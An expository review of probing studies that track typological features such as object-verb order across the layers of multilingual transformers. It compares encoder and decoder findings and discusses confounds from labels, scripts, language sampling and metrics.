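# Probing for typological structure across the layers of multilingual transformers: what accessibility in deeper layers does and does not establish

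## Typological features, layers and probes

Typological probing is a method for studying multilingual language models, neural networks that process text in dozens of languages with a single set of learned parameters. Researchers record a network's internal activity while it processes text, then train a small predictor, called a probe, to recover from that activity a grammatical fact about the text's language, such as whether verbs come before or after their objects. They repeat this at each of the network's successive processing steps, called layers, and plot the scores as a curve. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee et al., 2026) reported that such facts become easier to recover in deeper layers, those closer to the network's output. Whether this means that successive layers build up an abstract representation of grammar depends on what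 the labels, the layers and the probes are.

### Object-verb and verb-object languages

Linguistic typology classifies languages by structure, regardless of ancestry. A typological feature is a property used to sort whole languages into classes, and the order of object and verb is among the best studied. In the English sentence "The dog chased the cat", the object (the cat) follows the verb. In Japanese, the object comes before the verb, so "John read the letter" is *John ga tegami o yonda*, roughly "John letter read". Linguists call English a verb-object (VO) language and Japanese an object-verb (OV) language. In *Order of Object and Verb*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), Matthew Dryer counts 712 OV languages, 705 VO languages and 101 in which neither order dominates. He classifies Hindi and Japanese as OV and Spanish as VO.

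Hindi and Japanese share subject-object-verb order but belong to different language families and use different scripts. Hindi is distantly related to English and Spanish, so a classification by ancestry would group it with them, while a classification by word order would group it with Japanese.

The label summarises usage across a language, and individual sentences can depart from it. In *Order of Subject, Object and Verb*, Dryer calls an order dominant when it is the most common one in a language that allows several. Russian word order is flexible, but subject-verb-object order is dominant, so Russian counts as an SVO language. French speakers put the object before the verb in *je le vois* ("I him see"), but French is still VO because the atlas considers only objects that contain a noun. German has VO order in *Anna trinkt Wasser* ("Anna drinks water") and OV order in the subordinate clause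 *dass Anna Wasser trinkt*, so Dryer lists it among the languages with no dominant order. Every sentence of a language gets the same typological label, so even a Hindi sentence with no object is labelled OV.

### Multilingual transformers and their layers

Researchers probe for such features in transformers, neural networks that process text in a series of layers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers called a vector. Each layer then recomputes every vector, first in an attention stage that draws in information from other tokens and then in a feed-forward stage that transforms each vector separately. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations for that text. Google's Multilingual BERT (mBERT) has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, so a ten-token Hindi sentence has 7,680 activations at each layer.

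Such a model is multilingual because of its training text. mBERT learned from Wikipedia pages in 104 languages, with one shared word-piece vocabulary and no marker for the language of each sentence (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019, *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*). Nobody labelled Hindi as an OV language for the model, so any trace of that fact in its activations comes from the text.

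Pires and colleagues also found some evidence that word order affects mBERT's performance. When they trained it to tag parts of speech in one language and tested it in another, accuracy averaged 81.6% if both languages had subject-verb-object order, and 66.5% if the training language had that order and the test language had subject-object-verb order. They concluded that transfer works best between languages with the same order. But after training on a subject-object-verb language, accuracy was almost the same on other languages of that order (64.2%) as on subject-verb-object languages (64.0%). Most of the subject-verb-object languages in the sample are European, so shared ancestry and contact may explain part of the gap after subject-verb-object training.

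Multilingual transformers are either encoders or decoders. mBERT and XLM-R are encoders, and XLM-R was trained on text in 100 languages. An encoder processes a whole sentence at once, so each token's vector can depend on what comes before and after it, and it learns by filling in hidden words. Llama and Gemma, which Verma and colleagues studied in sizes from about one to nine billion parameters, are decoders. A decoder learns by predicting the next token, and each token's vector depends only on the text up to that point. This difference matters for word order. At the object of a simple English sentence, a decoder's activations can already reflect the verb, but in a Hindi sentence the verb comes after the object. An encoder's activations can reflect the verb in both cases.

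### How a probe works

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio with an influential early example of probing successive layers. They trained a linear classifier on each layer of image-recognition networks and, according to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), found that the image classes became easier to separate with depth. This is expected, because training an image classifier pushes its last layer towards this separation. Language models are not trained to output "OV" or "VO", so a rise in typological probe accuracy with depth needs some other explanation.

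Choenni and Shutova (2020), in *What does it mean to be language-agnostic?*, probed mBERT, XLM-R and two other encoders for 25 typological features from WALS. They froze each model so that only the probe would learn. They then ran 10,000 sentences per language through the model and, for mBERT, averaged the activations over the tokens to get one vector per sentence. Each vector was labelled with its language's WALS value. They trained the probe to predict these labels on seven languages (Russian, Danish, Czech, Portuguese, Hindi, Macedonian and Italian) and tested it on a close relative of each (Ukrainian, Swedish, Polish, Spanish, Marathi, Bulgarian and French). Repeating this at every layer, with a new probe each time, gives a curve of probe performance by layer.

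The simplest probe is linear. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives it as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and ŷ is its prediction. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from W, sums the results and adds b. For classification, the function g turns the sums into probabilities; for regression, where the target is a number, it usually leaves them unchanged. Choenni and Shutova used a slightly larger probe, with one hidden layer of 100 units, and saw no marked differences with similar designs.

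Researchers keep probes small because a flexible probe's high score may owe more to its own capacity to learn than to anything the model has done. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Their control tasks, which use randomly assigned labels, measure how much a probe can learn in this way.

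A transformer computes each layer's activations from those of the layer below, so a deeper layer cannot hold more information about the input text than an earlier one, but it can hold that information in a form that a simple probe handles more easily. For this reason, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* separates whether information is present from whether a linear probe can extract it. The second is called accessibility, meaning how well a given kind of probe can predict a property from a layer.

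### Accuracy, macro-F1 and R²

Researchers score a probe on held-out data, which it did not see in training. Accuracy is the share of its predictions that are correct. Only Marathi is OV among the seven test languages in Choenni and Shutova's experiment. With equal numbers of sentences per language, a probe that always answered VO would therefore be right for six of the seven languages, an accuracy of 0.86, without learning anything about word order.

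Macro-F1 guards against this. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either of them is low. For the VO class, precision is the share of the probe's "VO" answers that are right, and recall is the share of VO sentences that the probe labels VO. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The probe that always answers VO scores 0.92 on the VO class and 0 on the OV class, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.46. Choenni and Shutova got the same figure, 0.462, when they replaced the encoders' weights with random ones and the probe defaulted to the most common answer. With the trained weights, probes on the top layer reached 1.0 for mBERT and 0.999 for XLM-R.

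R², the usual score for regression, is one minus the ratio of the sum of the probe's squared errors to the sum of the labels' squared distances from their average. If VO is coded as 0 and OV as 1, a probe might predict 0.1 for English, 0.3 for Spanish, 0.8 for Hindi and 0.6 for Japanese. Its squared errors add up to 0.30. The average label is 0.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 1, so R² is 0.70. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. On languages outside its training set, a probe can do worse than predicting the average, making R² negative.

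### The language as the unit of evidence

mBERT's perfect score for object-verb order looks like the verdict of tens of thousands of test sentences. For the OV class, however, everything the probe learned came from Hindi, and everything the test measured came from Marathi. Ten thousand Hindi sentences all repeat a single observation, that Hindi is an OV language. They fix the position of Hindi among the activations more precisely than a hundred sentences would, but they add nothing on whether Japanese or Turkish lies anywhere near. In evidence about a typological feature, ten thousand sentences of Hindi are one data point.

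Hindi and Marathi are also closely related, and both use the Devanagari script, while the other twelve languages in the experiment use Latin or Cyrillic letters. A probe that had only learned to tell Devanagari from other scripts would also have scored 1.0. Choenni and Shutova considered whether their probe was merely recognising related languages, and responded with cases where it predicted the right value for a test language even though the paired training language had a different one. Those cases involve other features. The same check can't be applied to the order of object and verb, because the two languages in every pair have the same value.

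If Choenni and Shutova had tested their probe on new sentences from the training languages, it could have reached a perfect score just by identifying the language of each sentence, such as Hindi. The test data therefore needs to come from languages the probe was not trained on. Verma and colleagues divided their languages into five groups and tested on each group in turn after fitting on the other four. They averaged the activations over all the text of a language, so that each language contributed one vector per layer, and fitted a separate regression for each component of that vector. Their sample size is therefore the number of languages. Because that number was small, they used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, to keep the estimates stable.

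### Predicted, represented, used

Suppose a probe at a model's tenth layer separates Hindi and Japanese from English and Spanish, and correctly labels many languages it wasn't trained on. Saying that the model "represents" word order at that layer could mean several things. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations (2026)*, a paper on models that control robots, notes that such claims can mean anything from being able to extract a correlated signal to being able to steer the model by editing that signal. For typological features, it helps to distinguish three claims: a probe can predict the property from a layer, the layer represents the property as an abstraction, and the model uses the property.

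A good score on unseen languages supports only the claim about prediction and leaves open what the probe relies on. *Representation in large language models (2025)* repeats Levinstein and Herrmann's worry that we can seldom know whether a probe tracks the property of interest or another property that happened to correlate with it in the training data. Many typological features correlate in this way. Dryer observes that OV languages tend to have postpositions, where VO languages have prepositions, and to put a possessor before the noun. A probe that responded to postpositions would therefore predict word order well. It would at least be responding to grammar, unlike a probe that responded to a script such as Devanagari.

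For a layer to represent object-verb (OV) order as an abstraction, the activations for Hindi, Japanese and other OV languages would have to share something because of their word order, whatever the languages' family, script or vocabulary. Separating one set of languages from another requires much less, because a probe can use any difference between the sets.

A model uses a representation when its later layers compute with it. If Llama uses a representation of OV order when it writes Hindi, removing that representation should disrupt where it places verbs. A probe cannot show this, because it is added from outside and the model runs the same way without it. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses. *Representation in large language models* partly defends small probes on the grounds that a network's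 later layers can compute anything a small linear probe can, so what the probe extracts is at least available to them. But the model may not use what is available, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that probing alone does not establish that a model needs what the probe finds.

Low probe scores are just as hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a low score that a property is absent, since the activations may encode it in a form that the probe cannot detect. A model could therefore use a grammatical property at a layer where a linear probe scores badly, so scores that start low and rise across layers do not by themselves show where the model acquires the property.

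Each point on such a curve measures how well one kind of probe predicts a typological feature from the model's activations for a limited number of languages. What can a researcher conclude about the model's grammar when the curve rises with depth?

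## What studies of successive layers have found

Verma and colleagues found that typological structure became more accessible with depth in two small decoders, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Encoder studies from 2020 and 2022 found flat curves, falling curves, and one curve that fell and then recovered in the last layer. Two of those studies reported conflicting results for the same models. The teams also measured different things, so a curve is hard to interpret without knowing how the study was designed.

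### Ancestry in early layers, sound systems in late ones

Verma and colleagues took their labels from lang2vec, a software package that converts entries in linguistic databases into a list of numbers for each language. They plotted a curve for each of three groups of labels: syntax (which includes word order), phonology (the sound system) and genealogy (the families a language belongs to), which is not a typological feature.

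Verma and colleagues took activations from the feed-forward stage of each layer, where every neuron gives one number per token. They also passed these activations through sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that re-express a layer's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Llama's SAEs allow 32 active features per token. Gemma's SAEs have no fixed limit, so the team kept the 200 most active features. They use "unit" for both neurons and SAE features.

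They studied neurons that respond selectively to particular languages. To find them, they measured how often each neuron was active in each language, rescaled these rates to add up to one, and computed their entropy, which measures how evenly the activity is spread across languages. A neuron that fired on 40% of Hindi tokens and 1% of the tokens of every other language would have low entropy, and one that fired equally often in every language would have the highest possible. Of the neurons active often enough to count, they kept the 1% with the lowest entropy. They then ran one regression per neuron and label, and plotted averages of the best R² scores in each group of labels. The height of the curve at a layer therefore depends on that layer's best few neurons.

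Verma and colleagues present their layer results as curves and a verbal description, without a table of values. For SAE features in Llama-3.2-1B, linear probes could decode genealogy from the early layers onwards but phonology only in the deepest layers. They report the same ordering for Llama's neurons and for Gemma, and conclude that models build up linguistic abstraction gradually with depth. They do not say where syntax, the group that contains verb-object order, falls in this sequence.

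The ordering is consistent with their conclusion, but also with simpler explanations. Related languages share words and spellings, so a probe could detect a language's ancestry in a layer close to the input even if the model had done no grammatical analysis. Phonology is a strange test of abstraction for a model trained on text, because the model has access to a language's sounds only through its spelling. Phonology's late rise may therefore reflect some other difference between languages that correlates with their sound systems.

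In Llama's early layers, SAE features gave better scores than neurons for all three groups of labels. This advantage shrank with depth, and in the later layers neurons did better. Verma and colleagues suggest that the SAEs amplify weak signals that are spread thinly over the early neurons. If so, the early layers already contain the information, and neuron scores rise with depth partly because the information changes form in a way that makes single neurons more informative.

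Gemma shows a flatter pattern. Neurons scored higher than SAE features for genealogy and syntax and lower for phonology, and these gaps stayed about the same from layer to layer. The gap between the two models' neuron scores was large in the early layers, especially for phonology, and narrowed sharply with depth. Gemma has the higher scores overall, so the narrowing suggests that Llama gained more with depth. Verma and colleagues attribute the early gap to differences in architecture and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), and the narrowing to convergence on similar abstractions. How steeply scores rise with depth depends on the model, and Llama's curve is steep partly because its early neurons scored so low.

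### Distances between languages in mBERT

In their review of earlier work, Verma and colleagues say that typological information becomes easier to read in deeper layers of multilingual transformers, and they wrongly cite a 2020 paper on mBERT for this. The tables in that paper, *Probing Multilingual BERT for Genetic and Typological Signals* by Rama, Beinborn and Eger, show no rise with depth. Rama and colleagues also avoided probing classifiers because the choice of classifier and the amount of training data can change the outcome.

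Rama and colleagues instead measured distances between languages. They took lists of basic concepts, with the word for each concept in many languages, and fed the words to mBERT one at a time, without context. The PanLex list has 207 concepts and covers 99 of mBERT's languages, and NorthEuraLex has 1,016 concepts and covers 54. At each layer, they calculated the cosine distance between two languages' vectors for the same concept, which is zero when the vectors point the same way and grows with the angle between them. They then averaged over all the concepts to get one distance per pair of languages.

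They then tried to explain these distances with a regression:

d = c + α·gen + β·geo + γ·struc + η·phon + λ·inv

Here d is the distance between two languages inside mBERT, and the five terms on the right are lang2vec's distances between the same two languages in ancestry, geography, grammatical structure, phonology, and inventory of speech sounds. R² measures how well the five together account for mBERT's distances. Layer 0 in the table holds the token vectors before the first layer has processed them.

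| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanLex | .39 | .39 | .41 | .37 | .34 | .28 | .27 | .29 | .29 | .25 | .23 | .25 | .36 |
| NorthEuraLex | .39 | .45 | .48 | .55 | .54 | .50 | .46 | .43 | .40 | .37 | .36 | .30 | .40 |

With PanLex, R² peaks at .41 in layer 2, falls to .23 in layer 10 and rises to .36 in layer 12. With NorthEuraLex, it peaks at .55 in layer 3, reaches its lowest point in layer 11 and then rises to .40. In both cases, R² ends at about its starting value or lower.

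Ancestry was the strongest of the five predictors and followed a similar course, strong in the first layers, weaker after that, and strong again in the last. Structural distance, which comes closest to what typologists mean by grammar, was the weakest signal overall. Rama and colleagues had not expected it to matter for isolated words, but it did for PanLex. They had thought phonological distance might matter too, because related words and shared scripts go along with similar sounds, but it had no significant effect at any layer.

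They also built family trees from the distances and compared them with linguists' trees. With one clustering method, the best tree for both word lists came from layer 2. With another, the best tree for PanLex came from layer 6, so the choice of clustering method can move the apparent peak by several layers.

None of this contradicts the rise in Llama and Gemma, because Verma and colleagues predicted properties of languages from activations, whereas Rama and colleagues predicted distances between activations from properties of languages. A low R² at layer 10 means that the five lang2vec distances explain only a small part of what separates languages there. A probe might still find a direction in that layer that separates OV from VO languages. But the paper by Rama and colleagues does not support the claim that Verma and colleagues cite it for.

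### Flat and falling curves, and the training objective

Choenni and Shutova (2022), in *Investigating Language Relationships in Multilingual Sentence Encoders*, used probes to study the same seven pairs of related languages and 25 WALS features as in their 2020 study, and gave the layer-by-layer results in more detail. Besides mBERT and XLM-R, they probed two encoders that had learned partly or wholly from translations. LASER is a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, and it learned by translating. XLM is a transformer like mBERT, but part of its training was filling in hidden words in a sentence joined to its translation.

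Macro-F1 stayed level through all the layers in two of the four encoders, mBERT and XLM-R. In the other two, LASER and XLM, it was highest in layers 1 and 2 and declined steadily from layer 3 onwards.

A second test gave the probe a weighted average of all the layers and let it learn the weights. For LASER and XLM, nearly all the weight went to the first layers. For mBERT and XLM-R, the weights were close to even, dipping slightly in the middle layers and recovering in the last few. Choenni and Shutova called the results for mBERT and XLM-R somewhat inconclusive. The models might pick up the information early and keep it through the later layers, or the information might be spread across all the layers.

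Another reason for caution about the flat curves is that the probe scored above 0.99 on 11 of the 25 features at mBERT's top layer. Scores that high have almost no room to rise, so on those features a flat curve shows only that the task was easy for the probe at every layer.

Choenni and Shutova explain the two patterns by what each model had to do in training. LASER's encoder has to pass on the meaning of a French sentence to a separate decoder, which produces the words of the target language, so preserving the grammatical profile of French does not help with this task. XLM can use the words of either language when it fills a gap in a pair of translated sentences, which encourages it to represent the two languages similarly. mBERT and XLM-R fill gaps in text of one language at a time, so they must keep track of the language to avoid putting a French word into a Spanish sentence.

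Visualisations of the sentence vectors are consistent with this account. In LASER and XLM, the clusters for different languages merged in the higher layers. In mBERT, languages clustered by family at one stage but separated again by about layer 10.

However, the comparison has only two models on each side, and the models differ in more than their training objective. LASER isn't a transformer and has five layers, while the other three have twelve. XLM was trained on 15 languages, and mBERT and XLM-R on 100 or more. Any of these differences could contribute to the fall.

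If the explanation is right, a typological probe on a decoder could improve with depth because the languages themselves become easier to tell apart. Llama and Gemma predict the next token, so their last layers have to produce a word in the right language. Preserving or even sharpening whatever distinguishes languages would help those layers do this.

### Opposite findings for mBERT and XLM

A second study from 2022, Zheng and Liu's *Probing language identity encoded in pre-trained multilingual models*, covered three of the same four encoders and got different curves. XLM was stable across its layers, whereas Choenni and Shutova had found a steady fall. mBERT varied greatly, doing best in layers 3 to 8 and declining after that, whereas Choenni and Shutova had found a level curve. The two studies came closest on XLM-R, which declined slightly in one and stayed flat in the other.

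The clearest difference in design concerns mBERT. Choenni and Shutova averaged over tokens, while Zheng and Liu did so only for XLM and XLM-R, and for mBERT used the vector of a special marker that the model adds at the start of every sentence. An average over tokens contains information about the sentence's words from layer 0, but the marker's vector at that layer is the same in every sentence of every language. The marker picks up information about the sentence only through attention, one layer at a time, so a probe that relies on it should do badly at first and then improve.

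The marker could also explain the decline after layer 8. mBERT was trained partly to use the marker's final vector to predict whether one sentence follows another, so the top layers may shape the vector for that task. Choenni and Shutova avoided the marker for a related reason. It suits models that have been fine-tuned for a particular task, and theirs had not been. Zheng and Liu suggest instead that the top layers lose information about the language because users later fine-tune them, but they probed the model before any fine-tuning.

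The XLM results need a different explanation, since both studies averaged over tokens, but they tested the model on different languages. Zheng and Liu used only ten languages from XLM's training data, each time training the probe on nine and testing it on the tenth. According to Zheng and Liu's list of the languages XLM supports, at least seven of Choenni and Shutova's 14 languages were missing from its training data, including Danish, Polish and Ukrainian. The fall that Choenni and Shutova observed might therefore be partly due to how XLM processes languages it was not trained on, although they found no relation between a language's presence in the training data and the probe's score on it at the top layer.

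The studies also scored their probes differently. Zheng and Liu reported accuracy averaged over 67 features from WALS and a second database. On XLM's ten languages, the average was 63.9%, compared with 46.8% for BERT with random weights. In Icelandic, the random network did slightly better than mBERT (71.3% against 69.3%). XLM's average could fall only about 17 points before reaching the random baseline, and an average over 67 features could easily hide a fall in some of them. Choenni and Shutova used macro-F1, which gives less credit for always choosing the most common answer and so shows a loss more clearly.

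The studies also used different text, news articles in one and short example sentences in the other. Neither team varied one of these choices while holding the rest fixed, so the causes can only be inferred. For mBERT, a simple direct check would be to run the same probes on the same languages with both kinds of sentence vector. If the marker is responsible, the hump in layers 3 to 8 should flatten when the probe uses the average over tokens.

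Zheng and Liu's results also differ by type of feature. In mBERT, syntactic features were easiest to read in layers 1 to 3, and word order and vocabulary in layers 3 to 9. An average over many features can hide curves that peak in different layers, so a study that reports only the average doesn't show where the model handles verb-object order.

### Other recent work on decoders

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine the internals of multilingual decoders, but they either track other properties across layers or study grammar without measuring it layer by layer. The closest counterpart to the rise that Verma and colleagues reported concerns language identity. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compared language vectors, each the average of a layer's activations over many sentences in one language. The vectors became steadily less similar with depth and were furthest apart in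 layers 22 to 32. Linear probes identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) applied similar probes to five languages in every layer of six decoders, 268 layers in total.

Scores can rise with depth for reasons unrelated to grammar. *CLaS-Bench* found that the number of language-specific neurons increases sharply from layer 16 and is greatest in layers 24 to 28. It identified these neurons with the same entropy measure that Verma and colleagues used to choose units. If Llama-3.2-1B follows the same pattern, its deeper layers offer more candidate neurons. The best score among many candidates tends to be higher than the best among few, so the top score could rise even if no single neuron became more informative.

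Studies that look more directly at grammar or language relationships tend to choose a layer in advance. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) trained probes for concepts such as gender in 23 languages, but only at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, because the middle layer was expected to hold the most abstract features. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) clustered the language vectors of 19 languages at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Hindi and Urdu were the closest pair, although they use different scripts. Other groupings reflected a mixture of typology, script and similarities internal to the model. Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, measured distances between 38 Indo-European languages at every layer of 12 models and recovered much of the family tree. They averaged the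 distances over all layers before building the tree, so it can't show whether ancestry is more visible in early or late layers.

Two studies intervened in the models' computation, and their results suggest that a curve based on sentence averages can miss where grammar is handled. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied four decoders and 15 languages. At every layer and at several positions in the sentence, they looked for a direction in the activations that would change a grammatical choice when altered, such as "is" or "are" after a subject. The effective directions were at early positions, such as the subject, in the early layers and at the final position in later layers. A direction learned in one language often worked in others, more so when the languages had similar syntax.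 Averaging over all tokens mixes these positions, so it would show this movement only faintly, if at all.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) examined how decoders translate. The models studied settled the word order of the translation first, then its language, then its vocabulary. In most of the models, individual attention heads, the parallel components of the attention stage, responded to word order regardless of language. But the average activations of these heads did not cluster by word order, so a probe that received only averages could score badly on the components that handle word order. Verma and colleagues also probed averages, but from the feed-forward stage, and did not examine attention heads.

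Of these decoder studies, only the one by Verma and colleagues traces typological labels through successive layers. The table shows their curves beside those from the encoders.

| Study | Model | Languages | Probe | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Languages of the FLORES+ corpus | One linear regression per neuron or SAE feature; R² | Rising; genealogy readable early, phonology mainly in the deepest layers |
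| Verma and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Same | Same | Same ordering of genealogy and phonology; steadier gap between neurons and SAE features |
| Rama and colleagues | mBERT | 99 (PanLex) and 54 (NorthEuraLex) | No classifier; regression of distances between languages; R² | Peak in layers 2 to 3, fall to layers 10 to 11, recovery in layer 12 |
| Choenni and Shutova | mBERT, XLM-R | 14, in seven related pairs | Small network with one hidden layer; macro-F1 | Flat |
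| Choenni and Shutova | LASER, XLM | Same | Same | Highest in layers 1 to 2, then falling |
| Zheng and Liu | mBERT | 36, each held out in turn | Small network on the sentence-initial marker; accuracy | Highest in layers 3 to 8, then falling |
| Zheng and Liu | XLM-R | Same 36 | Small network on the average over tokens; accuracy | Slightly falling |
| Zheng and Liu | XLM | 10, each held out in turn | Small network on the average over tokens; accuracy | Stable |

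## Choosing the labels, the languages and the activations

Before training any probe, researchers choose a database of labels, a set of languages, a place in the model to record activations, and a text to run through it. Any of these choices can change the height or shape of the curve that shows probe performance across layers.

### How linguists make the labels

WALS, which supplied Choenni and Shutova's labels, has 192 features. Linguists consult published descriptions of a language and give it one value per feature. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, count 76,475 values for 2,660 languages, out of a possible 510,720, so about 85% of the table is empty. Coverage also varies by feature. The order of object and verb has values for 1,518 languages, but the least documented word-order feature has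 values for only five. Choenni and Shutova write that 100 languages have values for every feature. That seems too high, because even in the atlas's own sample of 100 languages, which is much better documented than the rest, Arčon and colleagues found only 95 to 159 features per language. A researcher who wants many features for the same languages will end up with few languages.

Grambank, a newer database, covers 2,467 languages and 195 features, most of them yes-or-no questions. *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (Yang, Hammerly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the coding instructions for one feature, whether a language has definite or specific articles. The coder enters 1 if the language has a form that, unlike "this" and "that", marks definiteness without also indicating location. The coder enters 0 if an otherwise thorough grammar mentions no such article and its examples contain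 none, so a language can be coded 0 even if its grammar never states that it lacks one. If the grammar has too little analysis to decide, the coder enters a question mark.

Grambank's coders do not always agree on the labels. *Neural models as typologists* (Östling, 2023) summarises Grambank's reliability study, which compared 7,876 pairs of codings. The two coders gave the same value in 48% of pairs and different values in 7%. Both found the evidence insufficient in 20%, and only one did in 25%. When both gave a value, they disagreed about one time in eight. We should not expect a probe to match the labels more closely than linguists match each other. Wrong labels lower the scores at every layer, and in a small sample a single wrong label can change which layer scores best.

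The lang2vec labels that Verma and colleagues used come from URIEL, a larger compilation. In *URIEL and lang2vec*, Littell, Mortensen and colleagues (2017) merged WALS with other sources, including a catalogue whose prose descriptions they searched automatically for terms such as "SVO". They turned each feature into yes-or-no columns. English has a 1 for "subject before verb" and a 0 for "subject after verb", and Malagasy has the reverse. A language can have a 1 for both SVO and SOV if both orders are normal, which suits a language like German better than a single label. But one WALS feature becomes several related columns, so an average over all the syntax columns counts word order more than once. Other columns record ancestry (German has a 1 for Indo-European, Germanic and West Germanic) and distance from fixed points on Earth.

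### Filled-in values

URIEL's sources supplied 94,227 syntactic values for 2,654 languages. lang2vec also has a version with the gaps filled by prediction, which contains 820,910 values for 7,970 languages, so nearly nine-tenths of its values are predictions. To predict a missing value, Littell and colleagues took a weighted vote among the ten nearest languages. They measured nearness by averaging the distances in ancestry, geography and already known features.

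Their own example is Slovak, for which URIEL's sources had no syntactic values at all. Slovak is probably very similar to Czech, so the method is likely to give it Czech's values. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on Czech and other languages and tests it on Slovak. If Slovak's activations lie close to Czech's, the probe will predict Czech's values and score well, but the score shows only that the model places Slovak near Czech, and nothing about Slovak syntax. With filled-in labels, a syntax curve therefore partly reflects family and region. Verma and colleagues could decode genealogy from Llama's early layers, so in that model filled-in labels would tend to raise the early part of a syntax curve and make it look flatter. In a model that separates families best in its last layers, they would make the curve steeper.

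Littell and colleagues reported that their predictions were 92.93% accurate in cross-validation, but simple guesses also do well because most languages share the same value in many columns. In *URIEL+*, Khan, Shipton and colleagues (2024) hid 20% of the known values in a newer version of the database. Filling each gap from the column's average was right 80% of the time, and a nearest-neighbour method was right 87% of the time.

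Even documented values are partly predictable from a language's relatives and neighbours, and filling in missing values strengthens this dependence. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, hid documented values and predicted them in several ways. Always choosing a feature's most frequent value gave a macro-F1 of 0.653, copying from relatives gave 0.714, and copying from geographical neighbours gave 0.733. Because of this predictability, the organisers of a competition described in *SIGTYP 2020 Shared Task* (2020) removed from the training data every language in the same branch as their main test languages or within 1,000 km of them.

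Verma and colleagues do not say in their appendix which version of the lang2vec labels they used. The package's documentation on PyPI, *lang2vec*, lists separate syntax sets for WALS and two other sources, plus an averaged set and a filled-in set. The sets taken directly from sources mark each missing value with a dash, which a regression cannot use. Verma and colleagues describe how they handled labels that do not vary across their languages, but not how they handled missing ones. They may have used the filled-in set, which has no missing values, or dropped the missing values without mentioning it.

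The version of the database matters too. Khan and colleagues' URIEL+ adds five databases to URIEL, including Grambank. This raises the number of languages with syntactic data from 2,269 to 3,730 and adds morphology, the structure of words, which URIEL lacked. URIEL gave distances for 4,005 languages, but it had no typological data for 1,281 of them and used undocumented default values instead, a flaw that URIEL+ fixes. Some of URIEL's other distances were implausible. It put Croatian and Serbian 0.71 apart in syntax, further than English and French at 0.46, while URIEL+ puts them at 0.00. Rama and colleagues used lang2vec's distances as predictors, so errors like this may partly explain why structural distance was such a weak predictor in their regression. URIEL+ is still 87% empty, and it has no information about scripts, which researchers must collect separately.

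### Languages that fit no category

Choenni and Shutova's probes were almost perfect on the order of object and verb but failed on the order of subject and verb. For this second feature, WALS gives Spanish, Polish and Bulgarian the value "no dominant order", which the probes almost never predicted in any of the four encoders. They were right for at most 1.2% of Polish and Bulgarian sentences, and for between 2% and 27% of Spanish ones. Macro-F1 on mBERT was 0.352, slightly below the 0.363 that the probe got from an encoder with random weights. A category that a probe rarely predicts can keep its curve low and flat across layers.

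Choenni and Shutova suspect that the encoders group a language by the order that was most common in training, without encoding how dominant that order was. The probe may instead have given each test language the value of its closest relative in the training set. French is evidence against this, because the mBERT probe classified 70% of French sentences correctly even though Italian, its relative in the training set, has a different value.

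Either way, the label turns a matter of degree into a category. Researchers can avoid this by using a treebank, a collection of sentences that linguists have annotated for grammatical structure. They count how often the object follows the verb in each language and fit a regression to these proportions. A language where the object follows the verb in 600 of 1,000 cases gets 0.6. The fractions in lang2vec's averaged set can't replace these proportions, because a 0.5 there can mean that two sources disagree about a language.

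Graded labels limit the study to languages with treebanks, and the proportions depend on the kind of text, because conversation and news may differ in word order. Serikov, Protasov and colleagues (2022), in *Universal and Independent*, used Universal Dependencies, a large set of treebanks that share one annotation scheme. They started with data for 172 languages and kept 104 after discarding treebanks with missing or unusable annotation. Almost half of the 104 were Indo-European. They labelled individual sentences for properties such as tense and number instead of computing proportions. Unlike WALS labels and proportions, sentence labels vary within a language, so a probe cannot predict them just by recognising the language.

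### How many languages, and which

Verma and colleagues do not say how many languages they probed. They list eleven for their romanization experiment: Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, English and Spanish. For an experiment that shuffled word order, they used "15+" from the same corpus. If they probed the eleven, they had six OV languages and five VO languages. If a neuron unrelated to word order ranked these languages at random by average activation, the chance that all six OV languages would fall on one side of the five VO languages would be 2 in 462, or one in 231. With 20 languages, ten of each kind, the chance would be one in 92,378. Verma and colleagues' curves follow the best neurons at each layer, so with eleven languages some of those neurons could easily have been selected by chance.

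These odds assume that the languages are independent, but four of the six OV languages belong to the Indic branch of Indo-European, so the group contains about three separate cases: Indic, Japanese and Korean. Adding Punjabi and Gujarati would increase the number of OV languages to eight without adding a separate case. A study needs several unrelated languages for each value of a feature, and the number of languages alone does not show whether it has them.

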